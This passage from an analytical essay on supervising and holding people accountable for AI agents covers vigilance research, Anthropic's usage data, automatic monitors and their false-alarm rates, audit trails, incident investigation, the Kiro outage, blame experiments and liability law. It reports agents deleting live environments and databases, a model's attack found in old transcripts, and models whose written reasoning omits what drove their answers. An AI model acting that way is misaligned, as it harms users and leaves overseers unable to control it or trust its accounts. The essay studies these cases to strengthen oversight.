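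Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer approving each step but monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the rate per turn can mislead because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. In an invented example where a beginner's turn contains ten actions and an expert's contains 30, interrupting 5% of the beginner's turns means one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of the expert's means one per about 333. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because users had received enough help to continue alone.

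The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The performance of Mackworth's watchers had already declined after half an hour. In a later Anthropic study, people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so supervising an agent has become a large part of many people's jobs.

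The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping helps only if it happens at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise hard tasks less than easy ones. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that it sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none.

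Usage data of this kind don't show what people should have done, how many harmful actions they watched and failed to recognise, or whether anyone was looking at the screen during an uninterrupted turn. The comparison by experience is also weakened by self-selection, because people who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product. They may have trusted it more from the beginning, or have harder tasks that need more correction. The study also predates Claude Code's switch from approval prompts to automatic checks, so a new user who lets the agent run today may not have chosen to do so.

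Outsiders can rarely examine such data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. The pilot is a start, but a company that sells agents still holds the main evidence on how well people supervise them.

### Keeping the supervisor useful

Companies can try to keep the supervisor alert, or arrange the work so that less depends on alertness.

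The most obvious approach is to require operators to stay engaged. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, but seldom checked. After the crash, it installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This would probably have caught Vasquez early in the trip. But the system can't detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it, and there is no equivalent for an agent's supervisor, who can look at a scrolling log all afternoon without reading it. Airport scanners do better by inserting images of fake weapons, which give screeners something to find and show who misses them. Bainbridge warns against making the automation itself fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A company should therefore tell supervisors that planted errors exist and point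 out each one immediately afterwards.

Rotation has good experimental support. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed near its starting level. Uber's revised rules require a break after two hours in the driver's seat, four times as long as Mackworth's watch periods. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer may need time to understand what is happening. If that takes 15 minutes, it uses up half of a half-hour shift. Rotation therefore suits tasks in which each case stands alone, such as checking images, better than following one agent through a long project.

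Drills counter the loss of skill and prepare operators to act, but they do little to help operators notice problems. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. At the test benches, the operator could test a few units by hand each week and occasionally diagnose a recorded failure without the agent's help.

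Automatic monitors do most of the watching and send only suspicious actions to a person. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through.

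A monitor can also produce too many alerts. Suppose the 20 agents take 1,000 actions an hour, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 89% of the dangerous actions but also flags 1% of the safe ones. The operator then receives about ten alerts an hour, of which

0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089

are real. That is one real alert in about 11 hours of work, among more than 100 false ones. The rate is within the manageable range, but the operator will soon expect every alert to be false. Lowering the false alarms to 0.1% would reduce them to one an hour, and would probably do more for safety than a modest improvement in the catch rate.

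Some monitors return control to a person when they keep blocking an agent's actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, if the agent can't make progress. This brings in a person when the agent has been behaving strangely, but that person may have been doing something else for an hour. The request should therefore include a short history of what the monitor blocked and why.

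The last remedy is to make the system stop safely when nobody answers. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She argues that if a process can fail too fast for a person to respond, and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build it without a reliable automatic response. Uber's design had no such response. When the car couldn't avoid a collision, it only gave an alert and slowed gently. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but most AI agents can pause. They need safe stopping points, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The time an agent waits for an answer before stopping also has to match the staffing. With 18 agents in the example above, about 55% of questions would wait more than ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit would often stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

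A safe stop should come first where it is possible, because it is the only one of these remedies that works when the supervisor is asleep. A well-tuned monitor should come next, followed by rotation and drills to prepare people for the few cases that reach them. A company that can't afford rotation and drills should run fewer agents.

### Who watches the monitor

One objection to automatic monitors is that they don't settle who is accountable, because an operator who can't be expected to notice the agent's error can't be expected to notice the monitor's error either. Bainbridge, who says that operators need alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", also asks who notices when the alarm system isn't working. Adding a second monitor to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to notice when the second one fails.

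People can end the regress by testing the monitor instead of watching it. Watching means waiting for something that may never happen, while a test is scheduled, takes a few minutes and has a known right answer. Every morning, the factory's quality engineer can try a forbidden change on a safe copy of the limit file and record whether the alert arrives. A skipped test leaves a visible gap in the record, unlike a lapse in an operator's attention.

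Several people are answerable for the parts of supervision they control. The developer of the monitor should publish how often it misses dangerous actions and on what kind of test. Whoever sets the threshold has to justify the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Uber, for example, chose its one-second delay to avoid false alarms, and had no independent safety staff to challenge that choice. The manager who decides how many agents one person supervises has to explain that number. The operator is answerable for responding to alerts, if there are few enough to read.

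The objection still has some force. A monitor built on the same AI model as the agent may have the same weaknesses, and a daily test finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. When the monitor misses something new, everyone may have done their job properly, but quoting the monitor's miss rate will not satisfy a customer with a damaged product. The company that deployed the agent still owes that customer an explanation of what happened in their case, which it can give only if it kept a record of what the agent did and how the monitor assessed it.

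## Recording actions and investigating failures

A company relies mainly on an audit trail to give such an explanation. This is a time-stamped record, protected from alteration, of who or what took each action and under whose authority. Agents usually produce long logs anyway, but programmers design those logs for fixing bugs, so the logs can easily omit what an investigator needs, such as which permissions the agent had that night or who approved its request.

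### What a record has to contain

Suppose a customer returns one of the factory's power supplies because it outputs 5.4 volts. The quality engineer finds that the voltage limit on the test bench changed one night from 5.25 to 5.52 volts. The log entry for that change should contain six items.

| Item | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Limit changed from 5.25 to 5.52 volts | What to restore, and which readings to search for |
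| Time | 02:14:07, from a clock that all the systems share | Which units the bench tested under the wrong limit |
| Configuration in force | Versions of the AI model, its instructions and the limit file; list of tools and permissions | Whether the agent was running as the factory intended |
| Identity of the agent | Bench agent 7 | Which of the 20 agents acted |
| Authority | The named test engineer who assigned the task | Who has to explain the task |
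| Approval | None requested | That the approval gate failed or did not exist |

The configuration is easy to overlook because it can change without anyone editing the agent itself. If a developer updates the model or a colleague adds a permission for another job, the same task may produce a different result. The record should also include the actions that a limit blocked and the files the agent read. If the agent raised the voltage limit because an old memo gave 5.52 volts, the factory needs to find that memo before another agent reads it.

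The agent must not be able to edit the record. The factory can detect tampering by adding a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry changes its hash, so the next entry's hash no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate every later hash, so the factory should regularly copy the latest one to a system that neither the agent nor the bench technicians can change. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package store they shared, so any log kept there would have been unreliable afterwards.

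### Two legal models

The US Food and Drug Administration's 1997 rule *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (21 CFR Part 11, eCFR) sets conditions for companies that replace the paper records the agency requires with electronic ones. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record.

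Part 11 also requires each signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A signer who approved a test limit can't later claim to have only acknowledged receiving it. The stated meaning establishes what the signer claimed to have done, but it doesn't prove that the signer did it, as the false stamps before the NOAA N-Prime accident showed.

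Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual and be used by nobody else. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for actions initiated under their signatures. A drug maker that gives an agent an employee's signing password would break the rule, even if the employee agreed. The agent can prepare the record, but a person has to sign it. Part 11 is weak for agents because it doesn't explicitly require the audit trail to record the configuration in force or the reason for a change.

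*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and deployer monitor the system. These requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 12 doesn't specify exactly what most high-risk systems must log. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The verifier's identity is the most relevant of these to accountability, but Article 12 doesn't require recruitment or credit-scoring systems to record it. A company that deploys agents would do better to combine Article 12's automatic logging with Part 11's requirement that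 signed records name the signer and state what the signature means.

The AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs, but some failures are discovered later than that. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts in August 2026, it found a January attack by one of its models. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the record.

### An agent under someone else's name

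Companies often let an agent work through an employee's account because this is quick to set up. Suppose the factory's agent uses the test engineer's login. The record then shows that the engineer changed the limit at 02:14. She says she was asleep, but nothing in the log distinguishes her actions from the agent's, so she has to prove that she didn't make the change.

The shared account also defeats controls meant to prevent the accident. If the limit file requires the test engineer's approval, an agent logged in as the test engineer may be able to approve its own request. In an emergency, the factory can't shut the agent out without shutting the engineer out as well. Nor can anyone search the log for everything the agent did last month, which the quality engineer will want to know first.

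The remedy is to record both the agent that performed each action and the person it acted for. RFC 8693, a technical standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes impersonation, in which the receiving system can identify only the person, from delegation, in which it can also identify the agent acting on the person's behalf. With delegation, the system can give the agent fewer permissions than the person has. Delegation takes more work because every system in the chain has to pass on both identities. If one drops the agent's identity, records from that point on show only the person.

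### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

When an investigator asks an agent why it did something, the agent will usually give a fluent answer. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was one such answer, and it may have had little to do with what caused the deletion. If the question contains an accusation, the agent may agree with it.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the results show that written reasoning can omit a factor that changed the model's answer.

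People also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions, like the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that never appeared. With an agent, however, the investigator can repeat the event. If the factory saved the configuration and everything the agent read, the investigator can restart the agent from the moment before the change, remove the old memo, and see whether it still raises the limit. Anthropic did this with its Mythos 5 model and learned that its own earlier explanation of the model's behaviour was wrong.

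A single rerun proves little because agents behave differently from run to run. Even if the agent leaves the limit alone in all 20 reruns, the true rate at which it changes the limit could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the ten faultless deletions.

### How to investigate

The first task is to preserve the evidence, even though people may want to get back to work. The factory should cut off the agent's access, then have someone who did not set up the agent copy the limit file, the permissions, the instructions and the logs before anyone repairs them. It should also ask the developer to keep the same version of the model available. The people involved should each write down what they remember before they discuss it. Physical evidence can sometimes replace lost records, as it did with Hubble's corrector, which had stayed unaltered for ten years, but software seldom stays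 unaltered that long.

Investigators next combine the records of every system and person into a timeline. Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. For example, the agent might change the limit at 02:14 and the engineer might approve a change at 02:20. If the bench's clock runs ten minutes fast, it records the agent's change at 02:24, and an unauthorised action looks like an approved one. The timeline should also show what each person could see at each moment, because an investigator who knows which of 40 messages mattered can easily forget that the operator did not.

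The investigator then separates the triggering act from the conditions that allowed it. In the example, the trigger is the change to the limit file. The conditions might include the agent's permission to write to the file, a missing approval gate, the old memo, and pressure to meet a deadline. For each condition, the investigator asks whether the harm would have happened without it and who could have changed it. The list of conditions could go on indefinitely, so the investigator can sensibly stop where nobody with a duty to the factory or its customers could reasonably have acted differently.

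### The substitution test

Once investigators know what a person did, they can apply the substitution test, which the aviation researcher Neil Johnston proposed in 1995 and the psychologist James Reason made widely known in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). They imagine replacing the person with a colleague who has similar training and experience, the same information and the same pressures. If the colleague would probably have done the same, punishing the individual is unfair and also useless, because the next person in the job will repeat the mistake.

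The test works better when it is run as an experiment than when investigators only imagine the result. If the test engineer approved a dangerous request, the factory can show the same screen to five other engineers without telling them what happened, and count how many approve it.

A whole group can share a bad habit, though, as with the false stamps at Lockheed. If other inspectors would also have stamped the turnover cart's paperwork, the stamp is still unacceptable, but their supervisors have more to explain than the inspector does.

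For an AI agent, the investigator can make the substitution directly by running another model in the same configuration. If several models raise the limit, the factory should look first at the task and the permissions. If only one does, its developer should explain why. Anthropic's comparison of its own models in an unsolvable exercise had mixed results: the older model did severe harm far more often, but the newer ones also did severe harm.

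The investigation should end in corrective actions, each with a named owner, a date and a test of whether it worked. The owner needs the authority to make the change, or it won't get done. Patient-safety staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs rank such actions by strength. Retraining and reminders are weak because they depend on people remembering, while a physical or technical change that makes the error impossible is strong. At the factory, making the limit file read-only for the agent would be stronger than a memo telling engineers to supervise the agent carefully, and the quality engineer can test the change in a minute.

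### Just culture

Investigators depend on people telling them what happened, and people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. In a just culture, an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. EU aviation law has defined the term since 2014. The definition protects actions that fit a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

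Denmark is the best-known example of the effect on reporting. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made failure to report an offence. It also promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, except in cases of gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The controllers had evidently known of hundreds of problems that their managers had not heard about, though the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

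David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who adapted the idea for hospitals, distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. A technician who types 5.52 instead of 5.25 has made an error. She needs support, and the software needs a check that rejects the number. A technician who gives the agent her own login because everyone in the department does it is engaging in at-risk behaviour. Someone needs to explain the danger to her, and her manager needs to find out why the proper route is so slow. A technician who grants the agent write access after the head of quality has refused it in writing, and then deletes the log entry, is at least reckless.

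The argument for keeping sanctions applies to that last technician. The threat of punishment can't prevent slips, because nobody decides to make them, but it can influence someone who is deciding whether to take a known risk. Colleagues who followed the rule will also stop trusting a system that treats her violation like a typing error. Sanctions should depend on what she knew and chose, not on how much damage followed, because staff learn to rely on luck when a company punishes only the reckless acts that end badly.

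The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), argues that who draws the line between at-risk and reckless behaviour matters more than where they draw it. A manager who set the deadline has an interest in finding the technician reckless, because that finding ends the questions about the deadline. Someone outside that manager's department should therefore decide, preferably with a person who has done the technician's job.

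### Blameless reviews and the objection to them

Software companies use a stronger version called a blameless review, or postmortem. The people involved in an outage reconstruct it together, assuming that each of them acted sensibly given what they knew. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) made it familiar throughout the industry. The written report contains a timeline, the contributing causes and a list of repairs, each with an owner. It describes what the on-call engineer saw and did without judging them.

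An obvious objection to attributing every failure to "the system" is that nobody has to answer for having built it badly. A careless engineer can keep causing failures that lead only to postmortems. The risk is greater with AI agents, because an organisation can attribute an outage to a complicated interaction between a model, a tool and a prompt, and then end the investigation.

Allspaw replies that engineers are still answerable, since they must give a full account and help prevent a repeat. This is a good reply for engineers, because honestly explaining one's own mistake to colleagues provides much of what accountability requires, and the consequences don't have to be punishments.

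The reply works less well for managers. If a review traces an outage to understaffing, no one at the review can fix the cause, and the executive who can may never read the document. Customers usually don't see it either. Blameless review therefore needs a second step, in which a named executive accepts or rejects each recommendation in writing and answers for the rejections. Companies also need a separate procedure for rare cases of recklessness. Reviewers should hand over such a case as soon as they recognise it, so that employees know whether the review is still blameless.

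### The Kiro outage

A dispute over the cause of an Amazon outage shows why records of an automated system's actions matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud services, failed in one of the company's regions in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that account and Amazon's response. Amazon also published a rebuttal attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

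| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering act | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A coincidence that AI tools were involved; the same could happen with any tool or by hand |
| Scale | 13 hours | "Brief" and "extremely limited"; no customer enquiries |
| Permissions | AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
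| Approval | No second person had to approve, although this is normally required | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Other cases | A second outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | No second event at AWS |

An AWS spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon. The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, and they disagree mainly about which part of the story to call the cause.

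If the Financial Times's sources are right, the triggering act was the deletion, and the conditions were the broad role, the agent's use of the engineer's permissions, and the lack of a second approval. Amazon is right that any tool could have done the same with that role, since an engineer with those permissions could have typed the same command. But the role doesn't explain the choice to delete a live environment in order to fix it. An engineer working by hand might have chosen a smaller repair.

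"User error" is also ambiguous, because the user could be the engineer who started Kiro or whoever configured the role, and these may be different people. AWS told The Stack, another technology news site, that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". If the engineer didn't expect the broader permissions, the person who configured the role has more to explain.

A comparable engineer might have done the same. TechTarget reports a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey concerns code, not changes to a running system, and SonarSource has a commercial interest in the results because it sells code-checking software. Still, they suggest that developers commonly let AI tools proceed with too little checking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial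 Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", which also suggests that the engineer's behaviour was not unusual. If colleagues could foresee the failure, someone could have required a second approval before it happened.

After the outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. A company adds a second reviewer when it thinks one person's judgement wasn't enough protection, so the change implies that the outage resulted partly from the lack of review and not just from one user's mistake. It doesn't prove negligence, since a careful company also improves controls that were reasonable at the time. It also doesn't show that Kiro malfunctioned, because peer review would catch a bad command from a person too.

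The measure may also leave some of an agent's actions unreviewed. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves the engineer's access at nine o'clock and the agent deletes something at ten, nobody has reviewed the deletion. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all.

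Four records would settle most of this: the instruction the engineer gave, Kiro's approval settings at the time, any approval request it showed and the engineer's answer, and the command that ran under each identity. If Kiro showed a request and the engineer approved it, the investigator should check what information the request gave about the command's effect. If someone had switched the requests off, that person has to explain why. If Kiro should have shown a request but didn't, the tool is at fault. Amazon has an internal postmortem, according to the Financial Times, but has not published one that answers these questions.

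A similar argument followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site. Amazon said only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It again blamed user error but admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. CNBC and the Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. The deletion may have had an innocent reason, such as correcting a factual error. An audit trail that preserves the earlier entry and records who changed it and why would show whether it did.

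Corey Quinn, a commentator on Amazon's cloud business, argues in Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon blamed its engineers to protect the reputation of a product it sells. Amazon had already said that it reviews every incident through its long-standing Correction of Error process. Quinn praises the company's handling of ordinary outages and offers no evidence that the internal reviews were unfair. His criticism of the public statements is stronger, because engineers who read "user error, not AI" in a press release may be less frank in the next review, even if its rules forbid blame.

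### The moral crumple zone

Quinn's complaint resembles Madeleine Elish's argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which she based on older technology. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the people behind it instead.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Other valves, which workers had left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they judged it from a connected tank. Because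 the tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and a large part of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made it worse, but she argues that the headlines left out the people who designed a control room with misleading instruments, the managers who had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance. The presidential commission described these wider problems, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

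The commission recorded that the operators overlooked two warning lights for the closed valves, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag. Elish therefore overstates the operators' case when she writes that nothing in the control room showed the valves' position. The correction changes the argument only a little, because someone must have let the tag cover the light.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft also switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The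 stall warning stopped when the wings' angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to trigger it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators named a combination of causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, and mentioned much further down that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the tubes. Elish traces part of this emphasis on the pilots to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, an autopilot that hands over an emergency to an unprepared crew has not failed, so the failure is attributed to the crew.

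Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to six massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public mostly blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents came to public attention only after months of inquiry, the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the machine plainly did not do what its designers intended. By this reasoning, operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident attracts attention immediately and the technology seems to have worked as designed. Accidents involving AI agents often fit that description; for example, when an agent deletes a database using valid credentials, its tools have worked as designed.

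Elish chose her cases to illustrate the concept, studied mainly American press coverage, and set legal liability aside, so her paper can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. It also gives no way to measure how much blame an operator deserves. The Air France pilots had time to recover, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe was streaming a television show. An investigator still has to ask what each operator could see, what they could do and how long they had.

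### Experiments on blame

Experiments can test whether people blame the operator too much, because the researcher can hold the facts constant and change only who or what made the mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and the second could override the first. In some versions, only the second driver erred, by steering the car off a safe course and into the pedestrian, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. In other versions, both drivers erred, because the first was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. If one of them was a machine and the other a person, participants blamed the machine less than its share of the error would suggest.

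In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how people assign fault when a machine hands over to a person. People eligible for jury service assessed either a crash of a partly automated car or a racially biased bail decision that a judge had made with an algorithm's help. They put most of the fault on the person who received the handover, even when that person probably had no fair chance to prevent the harm. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Avery calls this difference "fumble bias".

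The more moral capacity participants attributed to a party, the more fault they assigned to it. This fits the explanation that people look for someone who can deserve blame, and that a machine can't. But the finding is a correlation, so something else may produce both judgements. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides and discuss it with each other, which might reduce the bias or strengthen it.

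In other experiments, people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants judged mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. They blamed both less when the situation was harder, but they blamed the automated car more than the human driver throughout, even in situations they might have expected to be harder for a machine.

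These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving by itself with a person driving alone. Awad and colleagues, like Avery, asked how to divide the blame when a machine and a person shared the task. People may expect more of machines than of other people but still blame the person when the two share a task. The shared case is more relevant to most companies that use AI agents, because they keep somebody nominally in charge of them. A company that adds a supervisor with little real control may reduce the blame that reaches its managers without making the agent safer.

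Avery's last study found that teaching participants about the difficulty of handovers partly corrected the bias, though he calls for more research. Investigators can easily apply this by changing the order of information in their reports. If a report opens with the engineer's click on "approve", readers may look no further for a cause. It could instead describe the permissions, the text on the engineer's screen and the number of requests she had already answered that day before it mentions the click.

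## Legal liability for harm done by automated systems

An investigation can show that six people contributed to an accident without settling who has to pay for it. Suppose the agent on the factory's test bench loosens a voltage limit, and a power supply that then passes the test sets fire to a customer's kitchen. The customer could seek compensation in four ways, and a regulator could separately impose a penalty. The details vary by country, but the outline below holds in most.

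| Route | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | How autonomy makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator or deployer | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the loss | Nobody chose the harmful action, so the claimant has to find an earlier careless decision and show that it made such harm foreseeable |
| Employer's liability | The employer | An employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, in the course of the job | An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the claimant still needs a careless human |
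| Product liability | The manufacturer | The product was defective and caused the damage; often no proof of carelessness | Outsiders can rarely examine an AI model, which may also behave differently each time |
| Contract | The company that made the contract | The company broke a term, which caused the loss | The company may deny that an agent's promise binds it |
| Regulatory penalty | The company or a manager, to the state | Nothing; the regulator has to prove the breach | Some rules require intent, knowledge or a failure to take reasonable steps |

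Under product liability law, the agent is almost irrelevant to the customer's claim over the kitchen fire. She has to show that the power supply was defective, but not how the factory tested it. Autonomy makes liability harder to decide when software causes the harm directly, by giving wrong advice, deleting data or crashing a car.

Employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness, so a company could reduce its liability by replacing a person with an agent. If a technician carelessly types 5.52 instead of 5.25 and causes a fire, the factory normally has to pay for the damage, however well it trained and supervised her. If an agent enters the same number, the customer has to show that somebody was careless in setting it up.

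Reed and colleagues explain that regulators can't simply treat an agent as another member of staff, because it doesn't reach decisions as a person does and may accept risks that its user would refuse. But that hardly justifies leaving the victim of an agent's mistake worse off than the victim of a technician's mistake. Courts could treat both victims alike by asking whether the agent's act would have been negligent if an employee had done it.

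### A chatbot's promise

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

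In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees.

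Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", said it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. A BBC report wrongly attributed Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, and California legislators later relied on that report.

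The finding of carelessness is the least well supported. Air Canada supplied no information about its chatbot, so Rivers had little evidence besides the wrong answer. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and corrected its errors every week would have a much better defence. The decision also does not bind other courts.

Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline never produced the terms it relied on. Whether an automated reply is itself a binding promise may depend on how believable it was. A United Nations model law that Reed and colleagues cite makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. That exception would protect a dealer whose agent sells a car for one dollar, but it would not have helped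 Air Canada, because a 90-day refund period sounds normal.

### The defence that California removed

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

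Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the factory were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had changed the limit on its own initiative. But it could argue that faulty wiring in the kitchen started the fire, that nobody could have foreseen the change, or that the agent's developer had wrongly promised that the agent could not edit files.

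That last argument is very close to the one AB 316 bars. A lawyer can often restate "the machine did it" as "nobody could have predicted what the machine would do", which is also the core of Matthias's responsibility gap. The law does not itself make anyone liable, because the customer still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal ground.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant is known to have successfully used the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators answered most of that objection in September 2025 by amending the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The bill's ban on the defence is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts says.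 Its main benefit is that neither a developer nor a deployer can blame the software, although they can still blame each other.

### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. Under recital 13, developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

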